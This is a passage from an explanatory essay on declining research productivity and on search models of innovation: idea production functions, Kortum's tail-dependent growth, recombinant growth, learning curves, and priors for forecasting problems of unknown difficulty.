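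Another objection is that research now has other goals. Crop scientists work on pest resistance and drought tolerance, which may save farmers money without raising yields in a normal year. This would make yield research look less productive than it is. But to explain the whole decline in corn research productivity, the share of research aimed at yields would have to have fallen by 83% on the broad measure of effort or 95% on the narrow one. Some shift is likely, but one that large is hard to believe.

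The measured decline could also come from a change in who does research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) model an economy in which people differ in their talent for research. As more people become researchers, the average researcher is less talented and so less productive, even though the problems are no harder. They find that such declines are temporary. Dividing research spending by a standard wage corrects for this only if less able researchers also earn less, which is more plausible in industry than in universities.

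### Additive growth

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) proposes that total factor productivity in the economy as a whole rises by a constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage. If that is the normal pattern, a falling percentage growth rate is to be expected and is not a sign of trouble.

Callum Jones and colleagues, including Philippon, tested this on US data from 1890 to 2022. They let the additive model's yearly amount and the exponential model's percentage growth rate drift over time, and scored each model on its ten-year forecasts. They initially gave the exponential model a probability of 90%, and the forecasts barely changed this until the 1970s. After 1980 almost all the weight shifted to the additive model, whose typical forecast error was about a third smaller. The additive model also forecast better in 22 of 23 countries. It fit professional forecasters' predictions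 better too, which suggests that few of them expected growth to compound.

The amount added each year has changed over time. In the US data it roughly tripled between the 1920s and 1950, and Philippon finds earlier changes in the late 1600s and early 1800s. Growth can therefore look linear within each era but much faster than linear across several eras. Jones and colleagues now call US growth "conditionally additive". The additive model forecasts well within an era, but neither it nor the exponential model predicted the change in the 1930s.

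Additive growth makes the fall in research productivity smaller without removing it. On the straight line that Jones and colleagues fitted to the postwar years, productivity rose from about 1.08 in 1950 to 2.0 in 1987, so its percentage growth rate fell by nearly half. The number of researchers rose fivefold over the same years, while the yearly gain in productivity stayed the same. Each researcher's contribution therefore fell fivefold in absolute terms and about ninefold in percentage terms. Jones and colleagues accept that their model "does not solve the research productivity puzzle", which concerns how effort produces ideas.

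Their results also leave the value of β unclear. They suggest that it is close to 1, which gives a straight line when effort is constant, but measured effort rose fivefold. For the yearly gain to stay the same despite that rise, β would have to be about 3.6, assuming λ is 1. A β of 1 fits only if true effort hardly grew or the extra researchers added almost nothing. Jones and colleagues do argue that official research spending covers only a fraction of innovative activity, so true effort may have grown more slowly than the number of researchers. Nobody has measured the rest of that activity well enough to tell.

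*What's New Under the Sun* gives a theoretical reason to expect constant research effort to produce constant percentage growth. Suppose a cook with a fixed set of tools invents one recipe a year. The number of recipes grows by 10% a year when there are ten but by only 1% when there are a hundred, even though inventing recipes has become no harder. In many growth models, however, the tools improve as the economy grows. The same number of researchers, with the same budget relative to wages, can buy faster computers and better instruments each year. Under certain assumptions, this improvement is just enough to keep percentage growth constant. In the data, constant effort has not produced constant percentage growth, so either the tools have improved too slowly or the problems have become harder.

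### Finding ideas or using them

All of these estimates relate research effort directly to growth. Fort and colleagues instead studied the link from research to patents separately from the link from patents to growth. They found that patents per dollar of research rose about 50% over four decades.

They also estimated that a 10% increase in a firm's own research spending went with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the 2010s. The link between patents and growth in sales per worker also became stronger. If a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster at the start of the period and 3.7 points faster at the end. The decline was in the growth that firms' patents, size and age do not explain.

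These results differ from earlier work partly because the studies cover different firms. Among publicly traded companies, patents per dollar ended the period lower than they began. But those companies account for a shrinking share of patents, and manufacturers' share of all patents fell from over 70% to 30%. Studies confined to public companies or to manufacturers therefore miss much of the recent research.

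More patents per dollar is still compatible with a positive β. Bloom and colleagues measure productivity by percentage growth, and the same number of new patents is a smaller percentage of a larger stock. Research spending roughly tripled over the period, so the patent stock's growth rate would also have had to triple to keep this measure of productivity constant. Fort and colleagues report that the growth rate rose, with large swings, but they say their firm-level estimates don't guarantee faster growth in ideas. If β is between 0 and 1, patents per dollar should rise even as each further percent of growth becomes harder to achieve.

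The estimates of the second link are correlations. Firms growing for other reasons may also patent more, and a patent can raise one firm's sales at a competitor's expense without making the economy more productive. Still, if patents had simply become more trivial, their connection with growth should have weakened, and it didn't.

Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may now spread less easily between firms. They note that very large firms have regained their share of the most original patents and may be keeping rivals from using the ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Both explanations fit the unexplained decline in growth, but so would other changes in markets or regulation.

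The disagreement matters for policy. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that adding many more researchers is a sensible answer if the problem is a low yield per researcher. If the economy has become worse at using ideas, the extra researchers' ideas will add less to growth than one would expect from their number. Neither account explains everything. Chip density doesn't depend on sales, so barriers between firms can't explain why chipmakers needed so much more research for each doubling. The chip data, in turn, don't account for slow growth in the rest of the economy.

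Fort and colleagues also object to how economists use β. A researcher can always match the data by choosing a different β for each period and industry, but the theory treats it as a constant. The objection weakens forecasts based on the formula more than it weakens the evidence of a decline, because an estimate of 3 summarises several decades of American history and may not hold in later ones.

### How many steps remain?

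Even a reliable estimate of β would not show how much is left to discover, because advances can become harder to find while most remain undiscovered, as in the hypothetical mining region. The idea production function has no ceiling, so fitting it to the data assumes an unlimited supply of advances and can't test that assumption.

Bloom and colleagues wrote in the *MIT Sloan Management Review* that new concepts "have not been depleted" but are getting more expensive to find. Their data support the claim about expense, in the sense that each step costs more. Judging whether new concepts have been depleted requires other evidence, such as the physical limits on the size of a transistor.

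New fields also make research productivity harder to measure. Fort and colleagues define breakthrough patents as the 5% whose text differs most from earlier patents and most resembles later ones. They find that these patents surged with personal computers and the internet, fell sharply, and later began to recover. They cite Teng (2025) for a similar pattern in medicine, where chemists discover new functional groups of atoms less often but make new drugs by combining known ones. A researcher who measured productivity only during the fall would have seen a field running out of major ideas, just before people began to combine those ideas with other products.

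## What does a search through undiscovered ideas predict?

The idea production function relates research effort to progress, but its exponent β has to be estimated from data. Search models offer an explanation for β. In these models, a field contains many possible techniques of different quality, researchers try them out, and people use the best one found so far. The speed of progress then depends on how common very good techniques are.

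### Keeping the best draw

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models each unit of research as producing an idea whose quality is drawn at random from a probability distribution. If the idea beats the best existing technique, it replaces that technique and the inventor gets a patent. Otherwise nothing changes. Researchers work on many products at once, so good and bad luck average out across the economy.

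The number of breakthroughs doesn't depend on the distribution. After K draws, each draw is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one set a record is 1/K, or 1% for the hundredth draw. Adding up these chances gives about ln K + 0.58 records. The first thousand draws therefore produce about 7.5 records, and the next 999,000 only about seven more.

Kortum used this to explain why patents had not increased with the number of researchers. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in 1915 and about the same number in 1950 and 1985, although there were far more researchers by then, as Charles Jones (2022) recounts in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. If researchers make S draws a year and have made K so far, records arrive at a rate of S/K, which is also the growth rate of total draws. When research effort grows by 4% a year, total draws eventually grow by 4% a year too. The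 extra attempts then offset the falling chance that each one succeeds, and patents arrive at a constant rate.

### How the tail decides the curve

Progress also depends on how much each record improves on the one before. This is a matter of the distribution's upper tail, the part that describes rare, very good ideas. The best of K draws is typically close to the quality that only one draw in K exceeds. Finding it means solving P(quality > x) = 1/K for x, which gives a different result for each kind of tail:

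- For a Pareto tail, P(quality > x) = x^(−k), so the best draw is about K^(1/k).
- For an exponential tail, P(quality > x) = e^(−x), so the best draw is about ln K.
- For qualities spread evenly between 0 and a cap of 1, P(quality > x) = 1 − x, so the best draw is about 1 − 1/K.

A Pareto tail is heavy, so very large values are rare but not negligible. With an exponent k of 2, one idea in 100 has a quality above 10, and one in 10,000 has a quality above 100. An exponential tail is thin, with only one idea in 22,000 above 10 and practically none above 100.

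Suppose the number of draws rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

| Tail | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 | Effect of a typical record | Progress if draws grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 32 | 1,000 | Raises quality by a percentage that doesn't shrink | Exponential |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | Adds an amount that doesn't shrink | Linear |
| Capped at 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | Closes about half of the remaining gap | Levels off |

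The same thousandfold increase in draws improves the best idea 32-fold in the first case, doubles it in the second and barely changes it in the third. All three cases produce about seven new records.

If total draws grow by 5% a year, this thousandfold increase takes 138 years. With the Pareto tail, the best quality is the square root of the number of draws, so it grows by 2.5% a year throughout. With the exponential tail, the best quality is ln K, which rises by 0.05 every year, so its growth rate falls from 0.7% at the start of the period to less than 0.4% at the end. With the cap, the gap to perfection shrinks by 5% a year, but it was already almost zero at the start.

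*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), an earlier version of the model, proves that among fixed distributions only those with a Pareto tail turn a constant flow of patents into exponential growth. If the best quality so far is x, the chance that the next record multiplies it by at least y is P(quality > xy) divided by P(quality > x). For new records to keep raising quality by the same percentage on average, this ratio can't depend on x. With a Pareto tail, x cancels and leaves y^(−k). With an exponential tail, the ratio is e^(−x(y−1)), which shrinks as x grows, so the next record becomes less likely to double the best quality.

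In the Pareto case, β also equals the Pareto exponent, k, if no work is duplicated. Quality equals total draws to the power 1/k, so 1/k is the return to research. The β of about 3 for the US economy would correspond to a Pareto exponent of about 3.

Since 1971, chip density has risen in more and smaller steps than this reading predicts. A β of 0.2 would mean a tail so heavy that a typical record multiplies density about 150-fold, and three or four records would account for the whole rise. One way to resolve this is to treat density as the product of several factors that engineers improve separately. Ten factors, each with a Pareto exponent of 2 and its own stream of draws, would give a combined return of 10/2, or 5, and about 35 records over the same period.

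If the distribution of idea quality has an exponential tail, the quality of the best idea found rises with the logarithm of total search effort. Exponentially growing effort therefore raises quality in a straight line, like that of postwar US productivity. If effort stopped growing, quality would rise only with the logarithm of time.

### Combining old ideas

Many inventions combine existing things, a process that Kortum's model leaves out. Jones gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and the wine press. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman 1998) models new ideas as crosses between old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, 100 can form 4,950, and 1,000 nearly half a million. Even if only a small share of pairs yield useful ideas, those ideas can form further pairs, and the number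 of possibilities soon exceeds what anyone can test. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited by the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar process to explain the industrial revolution, except that people combine things at random rather than pairing ideas on purpose, as inventors do in Weitzman's model. As the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes it, any pair of components has some chance of producing a new one, any triple has a smaller chance, and so on. With few components, little happens for a very long time. Then the combinations multiply and technology takes off, although the underlying process hasn't changed. The model shows that technology can take off suddenly without a sudden cause, but many other processes would also produce a long slow period followed by a fast one.

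Jones combined Weitzman's idea with Kortum's. Suppose a recipe can either include or leave out each of N ingredients. There are then 2^N possible recipes, and the quality of each is a separate random draw. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and twenty make 1,048,576, which is about the same increase in draws as in the example above. If the distribution of quality has an exponential tail, doubling the number of ingredients therefore doubles the quality of the best recipe.

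The same happens at every later doubling. The best of K draws is about ln K, and N ingredients give 2^N possible recipes, so the best recipe has a quality of about N ln 2. Quality is therefore proportional to the number of ingredients, and if researchers increase that number by 2% a year, quality also grows by 2% a year. Exponential growth no longer requires a heavy tail, because the number of draws grows much faster than exponentially.

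The shape of the tail still matters, though. Jones works out the result for a range of distributions:

| Tail | Draws grow exponentially | Ingredients grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
| Lognormal | Slower than exponential | Faster than exponential |
| Exponential | Linear | Exponential |
| Normal | Slower than linear | Exponential, at half the rate |
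| Gompertz (thinner than normal) | Much slower than linear | Linear |
| Capped | Levels off | Levels off |

Jones's requirement seems easier to meet than Kortum's because the normal and exponential distributions are among the most familiar in statistics, though the lognormal is nearly as familiar and makes growth explode when ideas can be recombined. Quality has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm, rather than quality itself, follows the bell curve. Both Kortum and Jones explain steady exponential growth only by pairing a particular kind of tail with a particular growth rate of draws.

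One objection is that nobody could evaluate 2^N recipes, since 300 ingredients would give more recipes than there are atoms in the observable universe. Jones replies that most combinations are like "chicken ice cream", George Akerlof's example of one not worth trying. Researchers can dismiss these at once, just as chess grandmasters ignore most possible lines of play. The number of recipes that set a record grows only in proportion to the number of ingredients, so researchers can still examine those in detail.

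This reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. If researchers can tell that a recipe is bad without testing it, they must be inferring its quality from similar recipes. The model rules out such inferences because it assumes that each recipe's quality is independent of every other's. Jones leaves the case of recipes with related qualities to later work, but expects the result to hold if only very similar recipes are related in this way.

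There is good evidence that recombination is common. Jones cites a finding by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to over three quarters in recent decades. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) breaks anti-allergic drugs down into their functional groups of atoms. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were new combinations of known groups and 13% introduced a new group. In Teng's model, fitted to these data, removing recombination cuts growth by 80% at first and eventually to zero, because new groups become ever harder to find. Unlike the measured shares, this effect on growth depends on the model. Drugs with new groups were more valuable on average, so their 13% share understates how much new groups contribute.

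### Learning curves as search

More than a decade before Kortum's 1997 paper, *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) offered an explanation of Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production. It assumed that a factory's staff search at random for cheaper methods within a fixed set of possibilities and keep the cheapest they find.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, work through a simple case. The cost of each new method is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the chance that a new method is cheaper is also c. A cheaper method costs c/2 on average, so it saves c/2. The expected saving per attempt is therefore

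c × c/2 = c²/2

When the cost has halved, improvements are half as likely and save half as much, so progress per attempt is a quarter of what it was. The expected cost after t attempts is exactly 1/(1 + t), so once t is large, each doubling of attempts halves the cost. If the factory makes one attempt for each unit it produces, this is Wright's law.

Costs usually fall more slowly than this, by about 20% per doubling. McNerney and colleagues explain the difference by how the parts of a technology interact. For example, replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt may change the cost of other steps in the factory. In their model, changing one component gives new random costs to d components, including itself, and the factory keeps the change only if their combined cost falls. All d new costs have to be low at once, which becomes much rarer as costs fall. After t attempts, the cost of the whole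 technology is proportional to t^(−1/d). If d is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 21%, close to the usual figure.

Components that are individually hard to improve have the same effect, so a learning curve alone can't show which explanation is right. But engineers can map which parts of a design affect which others, so researchers can test the theory against that map as well as past costs. The theory also explains why some curves are bumpy. If one component is much harder to improve than the rest, it eventually makes up most of the total cost, which then stays flat for long periods and occasionally drops sharply.

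In light of Muth's result, a capped distribution on one measure doesn't imply that progress stops on another. If quality is defined as one minus cost, a move from 0.999 to 0.999999 is almost no progress in quality. But cost falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, so the same money buys a thousand times as much. When the same draws are measured by output per dollar, their distribution has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.

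The prediction depends on whether the lowest possible cost is zero. If no method can cost less than 0.2, output per dollar can't exceed 5, so cost and output per dollar both level off. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) describes Muth's model as including such a minimum cost, and Muth says cost reduction eventually ends.

In practice, the set of possible methods may grow. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* criticises Muth and later researchers for assuming a fixed set and leaving out the exchange between technology and science. A scientific discovery could introduce methods cheaper than any in the original set, and nobody could predict this from a factory's own learning curve.

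### Blind and guided search

In Kortum's model, researchers can't choose where to look. Cunningham points out in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that this oddly implies a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer. Models in which new ideas combine existing ones partly avoid this problem, since nobody can combine ingredients that don't exist yet. But researchers also have theories and hunches about which combinations will work.

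Cunningham's draft note compares possible designs to places on a landscape, where height represents cost and researchers look for low ground. On a random landscape, each place's height is unrelated to its neighbours', so the only useful knowledge is which places people have already tried. On a rugged landscape, nearby places have similar heights but distant ones don't, so a fairly simple calculation from the nearest known points is enough to estimate the height of a new place. A regular landscape has patterns that extend across it, and someone who detects them can predict the heights of places nobody has visited. Cunningham classes the discovery of viruses and planets as searches of a random landscape, and protein folding as a search of a regular one.

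The differences depend partly on what people know, as well as on the landscape. Before Newton, builders mostly had to learn about bridges one at a time, whereas engineers can now use Newtonian mechanics to predict whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it. A field may therefore look random only because nobody has found its patterns yet.

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models a search guided by predictions. A scientist's theory or an AI system gives each possible design a probability of success. Researchers test the most promising design first and work down the list. They stop when a test succeeds or when the next design's chance of success is too low to justify the cost of testing it.

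For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate molecules would work as a drug. Finding the first by testing in random order takes 91 tests on average. If a predictive model puts five of the ten somewhere among its top 50, testing those 50 first cuts the average to eight or nine. On a random landscape, no model could do this except by luck, and the average would stay at 91.

Better predictions can also make a search worthwhile. If a test costs $2 million and a working drug is worth $100 million, a blind test with a 1% chance of success loses money on average. Among the top 50 candidates, the chance is 10%, so a test makes money on average.

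In Agrawal and colleagues' search model, unlike Weitzman's older one, the chances of success of different designs can be related. Even a failed test then improves the predictions for similar designs. It can therefore be worth testing a design that will probably fail, if few designs like it have been tested.

However, researchers still have to test their predictions. If each test takes years, they must wait for results even with a better ranking. They can run many tests at once, but then they pay for some that an early success would have made unnecessary. Agrawal and colleagues find that faster testing helps most when researchers test one design at a time, and conclude that much of the gain from better predictions may depend on investment in testing.

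The gain from guided search still depends on the tail. Suppose better predictions make each test as effective as ten blind draws. With a Pareto exponent of 2, the best idea becomes about 3.2 times as good. With the exponential tail it gains 2.3 units, and near a cap it gains almost nothing. These gains happen once, so the long-run growth rate would rise only if the predictions kept improving.

### How well can researchers estimate the tail?

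Kortum's 1994 paper shows how much estimates of the return to research vary. In the Pareto case, the return is the growth rate of productivity divided by the growth rate of research. The number of scientists and engineers in US industry grew by 3.6% a year between 1957 and 1989, while productivity grew by 2.0% a year in manufacturing and 1.3% in the private business sector. The return is therefore 0.55 or 0.36, and the Pareto exponent is 1.8 or 2.8. But statistical studies of the effect of research on productivity usually find a return of at most 0.1, which means an exponent of 10 or more.

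A forecast depends heavily on which return is chosen. With a thousand times as many draws, the best technique becomes 45 times as good if the return is 0.55, 12 times as good if it is 0.36, and twice as good if it is 0.1.

Under the first two figures, industrial research accounts for all productivity growth, while the third leaves most of it unexplained. Kortum checked them against research spending, which was about 3.3% of what US employers paid their workers. With a return of 0.36, the model predicted at least four times as much spending, because research would be so rewarding. With a return of 0.1, its prediction was close to the real amount. This favours the thinner tail, unless inventors spend less because imitators take part of their profits. Kortum found some support for imitation in European data, where patent owners stopped paying renewal fees about three times as fast as the model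 predicted.

Patent counts offer another test. The number of record-setting ideas per year should stay constant if the distribution of ideas has a Pareto tail and effort grows exponentially. In Jones's model it should rise exponentially, because each record is a smaller percentage improvement. By 2019 the United States was granting 390,000 patents a year, 186,000 of them to US inventors, compared with the steady 40,000 a year in Kortum's paper. Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase. But patents had already risen in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge.

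Jones also uses Kelly and colleagues' count of breakthrough patents. The count rose more than 20-fold over a century, which is hard to reconcile with a constant flow. But it fell sharply during the Second World War, changed little from 1950 to 1980, and then rose about eightfold by 2002, a path that neither model predicts.

Other evidence suggests a heavy tail. If ideas came from a thin tail, the best technique in each industry would eventually be only slightly better than the second best. Productivity differences between firms would shrink, and so would leading firms' profit margins. Jones acknowledges that this prediction doesn't match the facts and that a thin-tailed model would need another explanation for such differences.

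A heavy tail in the data also does not show that ideas come from a heavy-tailed distribution. City sizes, incomes and firm sizes all follow Pareto distributions, and economists have shown that growth itself can produce them. Kortum notes that in 1965 Scherer fitted a Pareto distribution to the value of patents, but Scherer measured their value to their owners, and the model concerns the improvement in the technology.

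Measuring the improvements directly is difficult because records are rare. A million draws yield about 14 records, and an exponent estimated from 14 improvements has a standard error of roughly a quarter of its value. Pooling data from many technologies helps only if their distributions have the same tail.

Even perfect records of past progress would cover only the part of the tail that researchers have already reached. Suppose the quality of ideas has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 2 that ends abruptly at 10,000. After a million draws, the best idea would have a quality of about 1,000. Without the limit, there would be only about a 1% chance of having drawn anything above 10,000 by then, so the records would almost certainly look the same with or without it. If draws grew by 5% a year, the limit would begin to matter about 90 years later.

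## How long will one problem of unknown difficulty take?

Kortum's model describes technology that improves with every record-setting idea. Many forecasts are instead about a single problem, such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving a conjecture, where a partial solution is worth little. For such problems, Cotton-Barratt uses the threshold model, in which the whole solution arrives when total effort reaches the problem's difficulty, D. Since nobody knows D beforehand, the forecast has to start from a probability distribution over it.

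### Equal chances for every doubling

Cotton-Barratt spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, the number of researcher-years a problem takes. If a problem could plausibly take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, this log-uniform distribution gives one third of the probability to each of the ranges 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000. Spreading the probability evenly over researcher-years would put 90% of it above 1,000, which amounts to a confident claim that the problem is hard.

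If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the logarithm of D covers a range of length ln(y/x). By the time total effort reaches z, researchers have worked through ln(z/x) of that range, so

chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

In the example, the chance of success by 100 researcher-years is ln 10 / ln 1,000, or one third. Each doubling of total effort adds 10 percentage points, whether from 10 to 20 researcher-years or from 5,000 to 10,000. These returns are logarithmic only on average over the difficulties the forecaster thinks possible. Work on the actual problem produces no return until total effort reaches D, when the problem is solved.

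Now suppose that 100 researcher-years have gone by without success. This rules out every difficulty below 100 and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged, so 100 replaces 10 as the lower limit. The chance of success before 200 is

ln(200/100) / ln(10,000/100) = 0.69 / 4.61 = 15%

Before work began, there was only a 10% chance that the solution would come during that doubling. But that doubling also takes more work than the earlier ones did, and the median difficulty has risen from about 316 researcher-years to 1,000. The chance of solving the problem in the next researcher-year is 1/(z ln(y/z)), which is about 0.2% after 100 researcher-years and 0.04% after 1,000.

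### Without an upper limit

Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem can't name a highest plausible difficulty. *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) proposes a Pareto distribution for such cases. The paper applies it to the time until researchers have a clear path to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities), but the same reasoning applies to effort.

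One of their justifications is dimensional analysis. If a problem has no natural scale, the chance of solving it in the next doubling of effort should be the same after 100 researcher-years as after 100,000. The same should hold for tripling or any other multiple. Only a power law has this property. If a problem is still unsolved after effort z, the chance that it remains unsolved at a larger effort d is

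(z/d)^α

where a larger α means an easier problem. The chance of success from one more unit of effort is about α/z. The log-uniform formula gives the same rate if α equals 1/ln(y/z), which is 0.22 in the example after 100 researcher-years. The two distributions therefore agree closely at first and separate as effort approaches the upper limit. The table compares them, with α set to 0.25.

| Effort without success | Log-uniform: chance in the next doubling | Log-uniform: median difficulty | Pareto: chance in the next doubling | Pareto: median difficulty |
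|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 1,000 | 16% | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 3,200 | 16% | 16,000 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 7,100 | 16% | 80,000 |

Success is certain in the last row only because of the assumed limit of 10,000. A sensible forecaster would start to doubt that limit after 5,000 researcher-years without success. Under the Pareto distribution, success is never certain by any particular point, and the median is always the same multiple of the effort already spent.

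If α is above 1, the average further effort is also proportional to past effort, at z/(α − 1). With an α of 2, a problem still unsolved after 100 researcher-years will take another 100 on average. People call this pattern Lindy's law when it concerns how long technologies last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the converse, that if expected remaining lifetime is proportional to age, lifetimes follow a power law. If α is 1 or less, a few extremely hard problems make the average infinite, so the median is more useful.

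A Pareto distribution makes both very early and very late success more likely than a bell curve with the same median does. Suppose 100 researcher-years have failed and the median difficulty is 200. A Pareto distribution then has an α of 1, which gives a 9% chance of success before 110 researcher-years and a 10% chance that the problem takes more than 1,000. A normal distribution with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 40 gives less than a 1% chance of the first and practically no chance of the second. MIRI's *New Paper*, an announcement from the institute where Fallenstein worked, reports the conclusion that planners should put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution would suggest.

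That advice depends on the near-term part of the distribution, which is the easiest to criticise. Fusion engineers can see that no reactor will become economical this week, yet a Pareto distribution has its highest probability density at the present moment. We can fix this by removing the probability from the period that experts can rule out. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which applies related distributions to AI, notes that its framework can accommodate a belief that success won't come in the next six years.

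### From effort to years

To turn a difficulty into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how fast effort accumulates. Suppose that total effort stands at 100 researcher-years, the upper limit on difficulty is 10,000, and five researchers will work on the problem next year. Total effort will reach the median difficulty of 1,000 in 47 years if it keeps growing by 5% a year, or in 180 years if the team stays at five people.

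Cotton-Barratt points out that exponential growth in effort also gives every year the same chance of success. If total effort grows by 5% a year, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, and it takes 94 years to go from 100 to 10,000. Seen from today, the solution has about a 1.1% chance of arriving in each of those years. With a Pareto distribution and an α of 0.25, the chance in any year, given failure up to then, stays at 1.2% for as long as effort keeps growing. A forecaster could mistake this for a discovery that arrives at random over time. But with a constant team of five, the chance of success within those 94 years would be only 38%.

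### When the problem may be impossible

Both distributions assume that enough effort will eventually solve the problem. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance no amount of effort will, and that the remaining 80% is split equally among the three tenfold ranges, 26.7% in each. After 100 researcher-years of failure, the first range is ruled out, leaving 73.3% of the original probability. The chance that the problem is impossible therefore rises from 20% to 20/73.3, or 27%.

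| Effort without success | Chance that the problem is impossible | Chance of success in the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 8% |
| 100 | 27% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 71% | 29% |

Both columns rise, so researchers can rightly become more doubtful that they will ever succeed but more hopeful about the next doubling. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied how people handle this combination. In their example, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk, with equal chances for each of eight drawers. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%.

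Of 61 students, only 12 got the direction of both changes right, and none gave the correct numbers. Many insisted that the chance stayed at 80% regardless of the search. Falk and colleagues then changed the story to a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and a third of a new group of students solved it. The locked drawers make it easier to see that the chance of the letter being somewhere the search can't reach doesn't shrink as the search goes on. An impossible problem is like a letter in a locked drawer, except that in research each new drawer takes ten times as long to open as the last.

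The starting figure is mostly a matter of judgement. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives rough guesses for a collection of open mathematics problems: very likely at least 10% have no solution in the required form, and probably less than 40%. After the same 100 researcher-years of failure, a starting figure of 10% would rise to 14%, and one of 40% would rise to 50%. The figure also depends on how the problem is worded. Epoch AI's problems ask for a mathematical object that a computer can check, which may not exist or may be too large to check. A proof that it doesn't exist would show that the task was impossible, but it would also answer the mathematician's question.

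### Bad approach or hard problem?

The threshold model adds all effort together, as if it didn't matter what researchers had tried. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models each approach separately. A researcher can pay a cost to think up a new approach, which is either valid or flawed, and then divides a fixed amount of effort among the available approaches. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one succeeds at a random time, which is earlier on average if the problem is easy than if it is hard. The researcher can't observe which approaches are valid or whether the problem is hard.

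If the difficulty is known, the researcher's best policy is to work on one approach for a fixed time, drop it, think up another, and never go back, because each failure counts only against the approach that failed.

If a problem's difficulty is unknown, the failure of one approach can make an earlier failed approach more likely to be valid. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year's work on a valid approach succeeds 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. After a failed year on approach A, the chance that A is valid drops to 33%. If a year on approach B then fails too, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 63% to 75%. Because even a valid approach to a hard problem would probably fail in its first year, the chance that A is valid rises to 38% without any further work on A.

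A second year on A has become more promising relative to a new approach, even though its chance of success has slipped from 6.0% to 5.6%. That drop is small because hard problems take a long time to solve. The chance for a new approach has fallen much further, from 20% to 15%, and thinking one up takes effort. Wu proves that under the best policy, the researcher eventually returns to the old approaches. The researcher gives the first approach a certain amount of effort, gives a second approach the same amount, then works on both together for a while before thinking up a third. The effort each approach receives before the researcher thinks up a new one increases every time.

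The time spent returning to old approaches depends on the model's parameters. In one of Wu's examples, the researcher spends 1.06 units of time on each of the first two approaches, then only 0.13 returning to the two together before starting a third. The result also requires some version of the assumption that it is worth spending longer on each approach when the problem is harder. Wu shows that, under this assumption, the result still holds when approaches vary in how quickly they work. If some approaches look better than others from the start, researchers may return to old ones even when they know the difficulty, because the remaining untried ones get steadily less promising.

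The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows why it can be a mistake to treat a failed attempt as final. Ships listened for the flight recorders' beacons for 31 days and heard nothing, and two later sonar searches elsewhere also failed. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they then calculated the probability that the wreck was in each location. They estimated that the ships had a 77% chance of detecting the beacons if the wreck was within range. Hearing nothing therefore made the places the ships had covered less likely but didn't rule them out. A place with a 10% chance before the search would still have had about a 2.5% chance after it.

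Because they doubted that the beacons had worked, Stone and colleagues also drew up a map that ignored the listening search. In 2011 a new search found the wreck within a week, in an area that was highly probable on this second map and that the ships had already covered thoroughly. When investigators tested a recovered beacon with a charged battery, it gave no signal. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that searchers who had assumed the wreck couldn't be in the area already covered would not have found it. The search team had an advantage over most researchers because it knew that the wreck existed and lay within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position.

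In Wu's model, a researcher never stops thinking up new approaches if hard problems are merely slow to solve, but eventually stops if they are impossible. In the slow case, after enough failure, the most likely explanation is that all the existing approaches are flawed. The researcher learns nothing about the problem's difficulty from working on flawed approaches, so their estimate of it drifts back to where it started.

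The number of approaches that have failed therefore matters, as well as the total effort. Suppose again that a problem has a 20% chance of being impossible, and that if it is possible, each approach independently has a 50% chance of being valid. If researchers pursue five approaches thoroughly enough that any valid one would have succeeded, and all five fail, the chance that the problem is impossible rises to 89%. But approaches often share assumptions, so they can fail for the same reason, and five such failures are weaker evidence that the problem is impossible.

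### Partial progress, upper limits and new tools

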